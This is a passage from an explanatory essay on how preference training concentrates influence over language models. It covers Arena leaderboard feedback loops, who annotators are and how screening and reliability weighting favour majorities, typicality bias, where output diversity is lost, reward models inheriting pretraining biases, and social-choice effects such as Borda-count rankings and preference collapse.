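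LMArena also said that open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard's data, and accused the paper of implying a figure of 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because they define "open" differently. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding Singh and colleagues' estimate for models with downloadable weights brings it to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. Both sides therefore roughly agree on how the data are divided between open and closed models, and disagree mainly about whether the division is fair.

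The reply does confirm one step of a possible feedback loop that would create cumulative advantage among developers. LMArena says it deliberately shows the best models more often, to make the site more pleasant to use. A high-ranked model therefore takes part in more comparisons, which gives its developer more data. If the developer uses the data to make its next model more appealing to Arena's voters, that model could rank higher and bring in still more data.

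Arena calculates scores with the Bradley–Terry model, so a language model's score depends on how often it wins and how strong its opponents are. Extra comparisons mainly make the score more precise. They don't raise it directly, as extra exposure can for a comment on Reddit. The advantage can compound only if developers learn from the extra data, and the evidence that they do is the disputed experiment. Singh and colleagues also found that developers with more comparisons tended to have higher-ranked models, but this would happen anyway if the site shows good models more often.

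Even if the loop is weak, competition for a high rank gives many developers a reason to satisfy the same voters. A company that trains on Arena conversations, or releases whichever version wins there, gives all its users a model shaped by those voters' tastes, though most of these users have never voted on the site.

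## Who the annotators are and how some come to count more

Anyone can vote on Arena, but a company that pays for preference labels decides who supplies them. It chooses where to recruit, which applicants to accept, and who gets more work afterwards. A group can gain influence at any of these stages, usually through selection and only sometimes through cumulative advantage.

### Recruitment and screening

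OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using data from about 40 contractors it found through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI screened them. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompts and flagged text that might upset people. They also wrote answers to sensitive prompts and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI made the final choice subjectively, but looked for at least 75% agreement with its researchers on both the rankings and the flags.

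Of the nineteen OpenAI contractors who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. Their nationality may be a poor guide to whose preferences they passed on, because they were hired partly for agreeing with OpenAI's researchers.

A cut-off like this can greatly change the makeup of a pool. Suppose half the candidates share the researchers' taste in answers and agree with them on 80% of comparisons, while the other half agree on 70%. If the test has 40 comparisons and the pass mark is 75%, about 84% of the first group and 31% of the second pass. People who share the researchers' taste then make up 73% of those hired.

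Anthropic deliberately avoided this kind of test. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the company recruited American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, and others on Upwork. Its staff checked samples of their writing, expecting good writers to be good judges of answers too. When the researchers later labelled some of the same comparisons, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

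Anthropic also tried having workers review each other's conversations, but found that people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. As conversations became more sophisticated, it was harder to say which answer was better. A company that hires or pays workers based on agreement scores may therefore favour people who stick to easy questions.

Selection also skewed other early pools, in different ways. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that the annotators for OpenAI's work on summaries were more likely to be white and American. *LaMDA* (2022), on a Google chatbot, reports that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among its annotators and attributes this to how the team found them.

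### Who supplies most of the labels

A list of annotators can also hide how much each one contributed. At an early stage of Anthropic's project, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. If those 20 contributed equally, each supplied about 4% of the data, so one person's habits could noticeably affect the reward model. Anthropic's collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers was somewhat less concentrated. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that about 50 of some 300 workers made around 80% of the attempts.

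Volunteer projects have the same problem. More than 13,500 people wrote and rated chatbot conversations in 35 languages for *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), but a small number of them supplied a large share of the data. Among the 270 who answered a survey, 89% were male and the median age was 26, though the team advertised the survey on the chat platform Discord, which probably favoured the most active members. Spanish was the second most common language. The team attributes this to publicity from well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community, so a few enthusiastic people can affect who contributes before any labelling starts.

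More recent research datasets vary in how much they disclose about their annotators. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the demographics of 1,095 American and German participants, who each judged five answers, so nobody supplied more than 0.1% of the ratings. The public dataset MultiPref gives each of its 227 annotators an identifier, so outsiders can count each person's contributions. HelpSteer2, which is also public, has no such identifiers, so its users can see that annotators disagreed about a pair of answers but not whether the same few people were always in the minority.

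### When work leads to more work

Anthropic evaluated only its most prolific workers, picked those whose conversations were the most varied and sophisticated, and kept working with them. About 30 "select" workers, including some from Upwork, then regularly received high-priority tasks. Doing a lot of work gave people a chance to get more, which is cumulative advantage in workload. This would also affect the model's preferences if prolific workers' tastes differed from everyone else's, but a concentrated workload alone does not show that they did.

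The connection to preferences is more direct when annotators get more work for agreeing with others. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes projects that promote high-performing annotators to "super raters", for example because they agree with others. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reviews reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for preference training with a reward model. It describes keeping only annotators who agree closely with experts.

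How later work is divided depends on whose labels set the standard. Suppose 55% of the work goes to people who like brief answers and 45% to people who like detailed ones. The company compares everyone's labels with the majority label from the previous round, and the brief group agrees with it 90% of the time, the detailed group 60%. If the company allocates the next round's work in proportion to these scores, the odds in favour of the brief group grow by half each round. This advantage compounds, so after five rounds that group does 90% of the work, although nobody's taste has changed. If the detailed group had started with 55%, it would have gained the same advantage.

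If the company instead compares everyone with a fixed set of labels from its own researchers, the people who agree with the researchers get a growing share of the work whether or not they start ahead. With the same scores, a group that starts with 10% of the work would be doing more than half of it within six rounds. This process is repeated selection, and the final pool reflects the researchers' taste rather than which group started ahead.

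OpenAssistant contributors earned points and rose up a leaderboard when other users ranked their answers highly. The team suggested that points might one day also give people better access to the more engaging tasks. That would have compounded popular contributors' advantage by letting them shape more of the data.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

A developer can also leave the work as it is and give some people's labels more weight. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate each annotator's reliability from how well their labels fit with everyone else's. They assume that each comparison has a hidden true preference T, which is answer A, answer B or a tie. For each annotator j, they then estimate

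C(t, k) = P(j chooses k when T = t).

The calculation alternates between using the current reliability estimates to work out the most likely true preference for each comparison and using those preferences to update the estimates. An annotator's final reliability score is the average of C(t, t) over the three possible values of T, which is roughly how often the person is "right".

Huang and colleagues say that the hidden preference is a statistical summary and need not be the one correct answer, but their calculation still counts departures from it as errors. To see how this can affect a minority, suppose that 70% of a large pool of annotators always prefer brief answers and 30% always prefer detailed ones. In 60% of comparisons, everyone agrees that one answer is plainly wrong. In the other 40%, the answers differ only in length. Five randomly chosen annotators judge each pair, and there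 are no ties.

With a simple majority vote, the detailed answer wins about 16% of the contested pairs, because three or more of the five judges sometimes come from the minority. The reliability calculation starts from those results, in which people who like brief answers match the majority label about 97% of the time and people who like detailed answers about 74%. When two judges who like brief answers disagree with three who like detailed ones, the formula favours the two by about 36 to 1, so it reverses the label. That makes the minority look even less reliable in the next step. The calculation settles with reliability scores of almost 100% for the majority and 60% for the minority. Detailed answers then win only when all five judges like them, which happens in about 0.2% of the contested pairs.

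Both groups in this example answered with perfect consistency. The majority's lead raised its members' reliability scores, and those scores extended its lead, so the weighting compounded the majority's advantage. A minority of experts who knew that a popular answer was false would fare just as badly.

The method then weights each pair in training by how much reliable annotators agree about it. This has a milder effect, since a unanimous pair counts only about 1.8 times as much as an evenly split one. However, the method also drops every pair it classes as a tie. On MultiPref, it classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary averaging. Removing contested pairs may keep noise out of the data, but it can also remove cases where people's preferences really differ.

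Models trained with this weighting improved on 32 of 36 scores across two automated benchmarks. A benchmark score is an average, though, so it can rise even if the model serves a minority worse. HelpSteer2 also has no annotator identifiers, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone whose label was listed first as one annotator, everyone listed second as another, and so on. They argue that these positions still capture real differences in how people rate, but some of the improvement may come from dropping contested pairs rather than from identifying reliable annotators.

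On MultiPref, the lowest reliability scores went mostly to people who had labelled very few pairs, because the method had too little data to estimate their reliability properly. Their few labels already gave them little influence, and the weighting reduced it further.

### Asking the same person twice

A fairer way to find careless answers is to check whether each person's answers are consistent with one another. The brief and detailed groups in the example would both pass, but someone who clicked at random would fail. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined cases in two public datasets where the same person had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, 20% of these repeated ratings differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. In PluriHarms, where people rated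 how harmful prompts were, 36% did.

Some of these ratings can't reflect a stable preference. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion about, and paid annotators have to give an answer.

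Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms. This changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators had rated prompts as more harmful than the other half did, by an average of 13 points out of 100, so the inconsistent ratings did not simply cancel out.

This shows that a majority label can depend heavily on whom the developer excludes, but it doesn't show that the new labels are better. Two ratings between 90 and 100 can't differ by 15 points, so severe raters who score nearly everything in that range may look consistent partly because they use so little of the scale. Random answers would also pull the average towards the middle, which would look like leniency if most of the prompts were harmful. A filter could therefore remove some sincerely lenient people along with the random answers. Age,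 ideology and other personal traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, which is somewhat reassuring. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

Repeating questions also fails to identify annotators who consistently interpret the task differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every consistency test, and their disagreement will look like a difference in taste.

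### Changing who annotates

Differences between annotators matter only if they carry over into the model. Ali and colleagues tested this by training separate models on different groups' ratings. Their participants rated answers that a model with no safety training gave to prompts about gender. At least two people judged each answer, and their ratings of any given quality, such as toxicity or helpfulness, differed about 85% of the time.

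Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These figures come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds, not points on the scale. People within each group also disagreed a lot.

The team then fine-tuned seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the emotional awareness score by about 5 points, as did training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants'. Group size can't explain these differences, because each group supplied the same amount of data.

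However, the scores came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time but may still be biased. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites earlier research by Santurkar and colleagues, who found that preference training moved models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people. If GPT-4o-mini has the same bias, it could have favoured the models trained on liberals' ratings. The experiment is good evidence that changing the annotators changes the model, but weaker evidence about which group's model is more emotionally aware.

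How the team combined the ratings mattered more than who gave them. Fine-tuning lowered the toxicity score by 24 points when the team kept every rating, 23 when they averaged the ratings for each answer, 16 when they used the majority's rating, and only 4 when they kept just the answers on which everyone agreed. That last method discarded about 85% of the answers, so a lack of data may explain its poor result. Averaging and majority voting are easier to compare because both leave at most one rating per answer, and averaging did clearly better. A majority vote discards the information that some people found an answer much worse than others did.

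### Models as annotators

Many developers now use a language model to compare answers. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that this is much cheaper than human feedback and that early studies found it worked about as well or better on benchmarks. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, people write a list of principles and a model selects the answer that fits them best. The designers choose the principles, but how the model applies a word like "harmful" depends largely on its pretraining data. Inequalities in web text can therefore affect both the labels and the model trained on them.

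Using one model as the annotator also concentrates influence the most, since that model supplies every label. If five people each make the wrong choice 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong only 6% of the time. Asking one model five times gives much less protection, because it will tend to repeat its mistakes. If many developers then train on the same labelled dataset, their models all inherit those mistakes. Competing companies' products could end up sharing one model's preferences without any company having chosen them.

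This is still selection, no matter how widely the labels spread. It becomes compounding if a model's popularity as an annotator makes developers more likely to choose it again, for instance because developers start judging other annotators against answers that match its preferences.

### What a skewed pool gets wrong

Whether a skewed pool is a problem depends on what the annotators are supposed to do. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning their choices should count because they represent the people affected. Coyne argues that developers often mix these roles without noticing.

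InstructGPT is a clear case of extension. Its developers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". For that purpose, the 75% agreement test made sense, and it doesn't matter that many of the annotators were young or from the Philippines, provided they could predict what the researchers wanted. Recruiting a more representative group and training it to give the same answers would not answer the objection that a few researchers should not decide how a widely used model behaves.

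In its 2022 project, Anthropic treated its workers more as sources of evidence. It let them interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. On questions of fact, a pool of annotators needs knowledge and independent judgment. If each person is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five will be right 68% of the time and a majority of 21 will be right 83% of the time. More labels from the same few people don't bring this benefit, so having 20 workers produce most of the data is a weakness. Diversity also matters for spotting harms, since people may recognize dangers that others have never faced, but the pool doesn't have to match the population's proportions.

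The proportions of different groups among annotators do matter if the question is what a community finds offensive. The annotator pool is then like an opinion poll, and a skew is a sampling error that population weights might partly correct. Screening annotators for agreement with the designers would defeat the purpose, because it would exclude the people whose views are already underrepresented.

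Under the authority model, the annotators are what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". Leaving a group out wrongs its members even if the remaining annotators make the same choices, because the group has lost its say. Letting prolific workers supply most of the labels is like giving some legislators dozens of votes each. Reliability weighting is even harder to justify here, because it would take votes away from people for disagreeing with the majority.

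Coyne therefore recommends different procedures for different questions. Annotators who judge whether a drug dose is correct should provide evidence about facts, and weighting them by reliability could be reasonable if the developer can check their answers independently. A representative group should have authority over how a model handles political controversies. Coyne would mostly let the designers decide matters of style, such as whether the model sounds excited or neutral, because the product is theirs. That is debatable when millions of people use the product and have little say in it, and Coyne acknowledges that this approach, the extension model, risks elitism.

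Under the extension model, it is at least clear who is responsible. If a company selects annotators for agreeing with its staff, then presents the results as what the public wants, it keeps control of the language model while appearing to have given that control to the public.

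## Why familiar text is rewarded again after pretraining

Most annotators may prefer familiar text, and hiring different annotators doesn't remove a bias that most of them share. If they do have this preference, their ratings give a second advantage to wording and ideas that are common on the web, which pretraining has already made more probable. Reward models may add to this advantage, because developers usually build them from pretrained language models, in which some words and ideas are already more probable than others.

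### Annotators and predictable answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the first effect typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people come to like things they see repeatedly, and that they tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. As a measure of how typical an answer is, Zhang and colleagues used the probability that a base model, which has had only pretraining, gives to it. They assumed that annotators choose according to the reward

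r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x),

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and π_ref is the base model. If α is positive, annotators who face two equally useful answers tend to pick the one that the base model finds more probable.

To estimate α, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable answer usually got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with probabilities from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Each standard deviation of difference in typicality raised the more typical answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 42% to 47%.

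But equally correct answers can differ in clarity and coherence, which make an answer more helpful and can also make it more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, ran into this problem when they tried to produce pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. They read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. In one failed story, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, hasn't existed for centuries. Eight pairs is a small sample, and the researchers had chosen four of them as extreme cases, but part of α may well be a reasonable preference for text that makes sense.

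Length could also contribute. The opening words of an answer are usually the hardest to predict, so a longer answer can look more typical on average, and annotators often like longer answers. The HelpSteer analysis doesn't adjust for length.

Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five base models. The models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence because they couldn't match these answers for correctness, and GPT-4 had labelled one of the datasets. The lowest figures, 52% to 56%, came from summaries that people had compared.

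### How a small bias can grow in training

Even a modest α can have a large effect on the trained model. With the KL penalty, the best possible model is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Substituting the biased reward gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β) · exp((α/β) · log π_ref(y|x)).

The last factor is the same as π_ref(y|x) raised to the power α/β, so

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β).

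Suppose two answers are equally good and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Without typicality bias, the exponent is 1 and the trained model keeps that split. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6. The trained model's probabilities are then proportional to 0.6^6 and 0.4^6 (0.0467 and 0.0041), or about 0.92 and 0.08 after normalizing. The chance that two users get the same answer rises from 52% to 85%.

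This is compounding, because the first answer's gain comes entirely from its initial lead. A smaller β increases the exponent, so with typicality bias it also magnifies any lead that pretraining gave one answer over an equally good one.

However, an exponent of 6 is far too high for most real answers. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but their formula uses the whole answer's log-probability. If the reward depends on the average, the exponent for two 200-token answers is 1 + α/(200β), or 1.025 in this example, and a 60:40 split becomes about 60.2:39.8. The bias could still matter when answers differ a lot in typicality. By the lower HelpSteer estimate, a lead of one standard deviation would multiply an answer's odds by about 33 at β = 0.1. Because the effect depends on how the answers differ, a single exponent can't describe it.

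The formula should work better for very short answers, such as the name of a US state. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a state, it kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. When they asked it for a list of states with probabilities, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appeared in a public pretraining corpus. The model could therefore still describe the variety in web text, even though its direct answers didn't reflect it. Asking for several answers with probabilities also made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. However, these tests compare prompts, so they can't show that annotators' tastes caused the narrowing.

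### Where models lose variety

If typicality bias were the main cause of narrow output, most of the narrowing should happen during preference training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) checked this using Olmo 3, because its developers released a copy of the model after each training stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much this variety changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

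| Version | Imitating example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Most of the loss came from the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, which uses no preference labels. Think's fine-tuning examples came from only two other language models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some variety by training on examples from more sources. Versions that skipped the first two stages and used only reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. Preference training removed a good deal of variety from Instruct, but a GPT model judged some of the preference pairs, so this is weak evidence about human annotators.

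Some of the variety was worth losing, because base models make many different mistakes and a model that stops making them will give more similar answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss in variety remained on one programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions. The trained models' stories were much more alike than the base model's, but an AI judge preferred them more than 97% of the time.

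The effect of fine-tuning seems to depend on how varied the examples are. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, compared stories from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. In the team's own training runs, adding fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. They think the model learned to match the range of the examples, which was much narrower than that of the pretraining data.

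In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) found that fine-tuning can also restore variety. They trained four small models on people's answers to three large social surveys and measured how often two independent answers to the same question matched. Before training, three of the models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, the models' solutions were initially 0.74 to 1.64 times as similar to one another as human solutions were, and training moved them towards the human level whether they started above or below it.

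There is a mathematical reason to expect this. If p is the distribution of people's answers, q is the model's, and C is the average similarity of two independent answers on a scale from 0 to 1, then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q).

A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore be about as varied as they are. But this applies to learning from example answers, not from preferences. If annotators have a typicality bias, collecting more of their preference pairs will only measure that bias more accurately. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that such effects of preference training persist as the amount of data grows.

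A model's output can also be narrow without favouring what is common on the web. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city, which is almost certainly not the city web pages mention most. Across 14 models, they found that a few acceptable next words got most of the probability, while many other acceptable words were mixed in with bad ones among the less probable options. Making the model choose more randomly therefore adds errors along with variety.

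Whether training makes text more predictable is more relevant to typicality bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with short stories from two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They measured how surprising each story was, per token, to a base model from the other family. Training made OLMo-2's stories 7% to 9% less surprising and Zephyr's 24% to 25% less. Almost all of the drop came from supervised fine-tuning, and preference training didn't make the stories any less surprising after that.

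The two researchers then used the same models as judges. After training, no model's preference for the more predictable of two stories had grown by as much as one percentage point. With only ten prompts, they couldn't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most. This is mildly reassuring for developers who use models as annotators, since training that makes a model's writing more predictable may not make the model prefer predictable writing. However, OLMo-2's base model already slightly preferred predictable stories, while Zephyr's did not, so some preferences may come from the base model.

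### What reward models inherit

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Eight of the ten gave significantly higher scores to more common English words. All ten did so when the question asked for the "best" thing, and seven did when it asked for the "worst".

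Positive words are more common than negative ones, which could explain some of this. After the team adjusted for how positive each word was, the effect remained significant in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". The team suspects the base model's word probabilities leak into the scores. But annotators who like familiar words could produce the same pattern, so this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

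Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, separated the influence of the base model from that of the preference data by building reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and training settings. The Llama version ranked words about agency (individual goals and achievement) higher than the Gemma version did, while the Gemma version ranked words about communion (relationships with other people) higher.

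Ten published reward models showed the same difference across 54 prompts. On average, the ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for models built on Gemma, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for those built on Llama. The Llama models therefore favored agency only relative to the Gemma models, since communion words still outnumbered agency words in their top ten.

Preference training reduced the gap but didn't reliably remove it. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early, then stabilised about a third of the way through training. In runs with a second dataset, largely closing the gap took about 100,000 pairs or more. Two published reward models still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values too. Reward models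 built on Qwen favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and 100,000 pairs did not close their gap with either of the other families.

The difference seems to begin in pretraining, because the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to these words. The researchers also turned the formula for preference training around. If one model were the result of preference training on another, the reward that produced it would be

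r(x, y) = β · log(π₂(y|x)/π₁(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt.

With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, this gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The team weighted the log-ratio by the average of the two models' probabilities, so that words that neither model was likely to use had little effect. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

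If a developer uses a Llama reward model to train a Llama language model, Llama's biases can therefore enter twice, through the reference model and through the reward. The effect would resemble typicality bias even if the annotators didn't favor typical text. But most of this evidence comes from one-word answers, and the controlled experiments used small models, so the effect on longer answers is less certain.

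Reward models also respond to the styles of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on 4,800 answers. It measured how probable each answer was under one language model compared with a panel of others, which removes much of the effect of generally predictable text. The correlation with reward was weak on average, at about 0.1, but for some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. Reward models penalised some styles and rewarded others, so this isn't a general preference for familiar text. Some of the correlation may also reflect quality, because a good language model should give higher probability to good answers.

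None of this shows that reward models inherit the values of popular web pages. Christian and colleagues compared finished base models and did not trace Llama's preference for "Freedom" to any documents. That preference could come from the developers' choice of sources, their filters or other differences in training. Zhang and colleagues measured whether an answer was probable under a base model, not whether it resembled pages with many links or votes. A phrase can be probable because it appears on thousands of obscure pages. A direct test would be to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one with extra weight on well-linked pages, then build a reward model from each with the same preference pairs and compare their scores.

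## What happens when different preferences are fitted with one reward

Even without typicality bias, a reward model has to combine people's conflicting preferences into a single score for each answer. The method of combining them can decide which answer wins, and training can then make the language model almost always give an answer that had a moderate lead in the labels.

### A 70/30 example

Suppose 70% of annotators belong to group A, whose members prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability 0.9. The other 30% belong to group B, whose members prefer answer 1 with probability 0.2. If the developer pools the labels, the share favouring answer 1 is

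0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

The best-fitting reward gap for the pooled data is ln(0.69/0.31), or 0.80, which matches neither group. A reward model fitted to group A alone would have a gap of 2.20, and one fitted to group B alone would have a gap of −1.39.

The developer then trains a language model on this reward. If the reference model produces both answers equally often, the optimal odds of answer 1 are (0.69/0.31)^(1/β), where β is the KL coefficient.

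| β | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

At β = 0.1, the model almost never gives answer 2, although annotators chose it in nearly a third of the labels. The annotators and the reward model are the same in every row, so the differences between rows come entirely from optimisation.

The labels can exaggerate the majority even before this stage. Halpern, Micha and colleagues note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that many developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. If five randomly chosen annotators judge each pair in this example, the majority favours answer 1 about 82% of the time, and the reward gap nearly doubles to 1.54.

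Group A's 70% share could reflect its actual size or a skewed sample, and optimisation magnifies the lead either way. This is not yet cumulative advantage, because answer 1's larger share of the output doesn't bring it more labels within the same training run. It could become cumulative if the output affects the data later models learn from.

### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for cases where minority preferences virtually vanish from a model's output. The paper assumes that the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly and that training reaches the exact optimum, so any mismatch between the preferences and the output must come from the training objective itself.

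They mostly blame the reference model, because any extra probability it gives one answer over another carries over into the trained model's odds. If the reference model never produces an answer, the trained model won't either, whatever the value of β.

To see how lopsided real reference models are, Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In many pairs, the reference model gave one answer a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. Length may explain much of this, since each extra token usually makes the exact text less probable. A low probability for one wording also doesn't show that the opinion has disappeared, because a model can express the same opinion in thousands of ways.

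An appendix covers the effect of β. With β = 0.1, an answer that more than 70% of people prefer makes up more than 99% of the output, much as in the 70/30 example. However, real reward models often get the size of the gaps wrong, and β can partly correct for that. If the reward model had recorded the gap as 0.08 instead of 0.80, β = 0.1 would restore the 69/31 split. A small β therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has collapsed.

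Xiao and colleagues also propose an objective that replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. Its optimum is proportional to exp(r), so it would reproduce the 69/31 split exactly. In practice it led to unnatural text, probably because the reward model doesn't reliably score the many possible meaningless answers. They therefore kept the penalty for text that is improbable under the reference model. Compared with standard training, this version reduced the mismatch between the models' output and the preferences implied by the reward model by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT.

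### Choosing among three or more answers

With two answers, the pooled reward favours whichever one won more labels. With more than two, it follows a voting rule called the Borda count, after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define the Borda count of answer a as

BC(a) = (1/m) Σ_b P(a preferred to b),

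where m is the number of answers. This is roughly the share of comparisons that a wins. They prove that the fitted rewards put the answers in the same order as their Borda counts.

The proof is short. At the best fit, raising or lowering one answer's score cannot make the recorded choices any more probable. Setting the derivative to zero gives

average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of P(a preferred to b).

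The right side is the Borda count. The left side rises with r(a), so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues give a version in which some answers appear more often than others, and wins against the more frequent answers get more weight.

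*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which this rule overrides a majority. Two people rank three colours in the order red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But the reward model scores red highest, because red has seven pairwise wins in total (five against green and two against blue), while blue has six and green two. The fitted reward gap between red and blue is about 0.3, so at β = 0.1, with a uniform reference model, the trained model would name red about 21 times as often as blue.

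If the developer kept only the majority's choice for each pair, blue would win. Halpern and colleagues explain that fitting a reward to majority labels ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, known as the Copeland rule. A seemingly technical decision about storing labels can therefore change the winner. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that preference training also respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison, but one person's choice may be a poor guide to what most people want.

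*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the result also depends on which answers the developer compares. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so every answer loses to another (a Condorcet cycle). If the developer compares all three pairs equally often, the reward model gives all three answers the same score. If the developer never compares A with C, the reward model scores A above B and B above C, and predicts that 80% of people would choose A over C, when only a third would. At β = 0.1, the language model would then produce A more than 99% of the time.

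Labels can also disagree because annotators were given different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, and one trained on the harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time. A model trained on both sets did so 25% of the time, a trade-off between the two aims that nobody had chosen.

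### What Arrow's theorem implies

In the colour example, red wins only because green is available. If the developer had asked only about red and blue, blue would have won by three to two, even though nobody's view of those two colours had changed.

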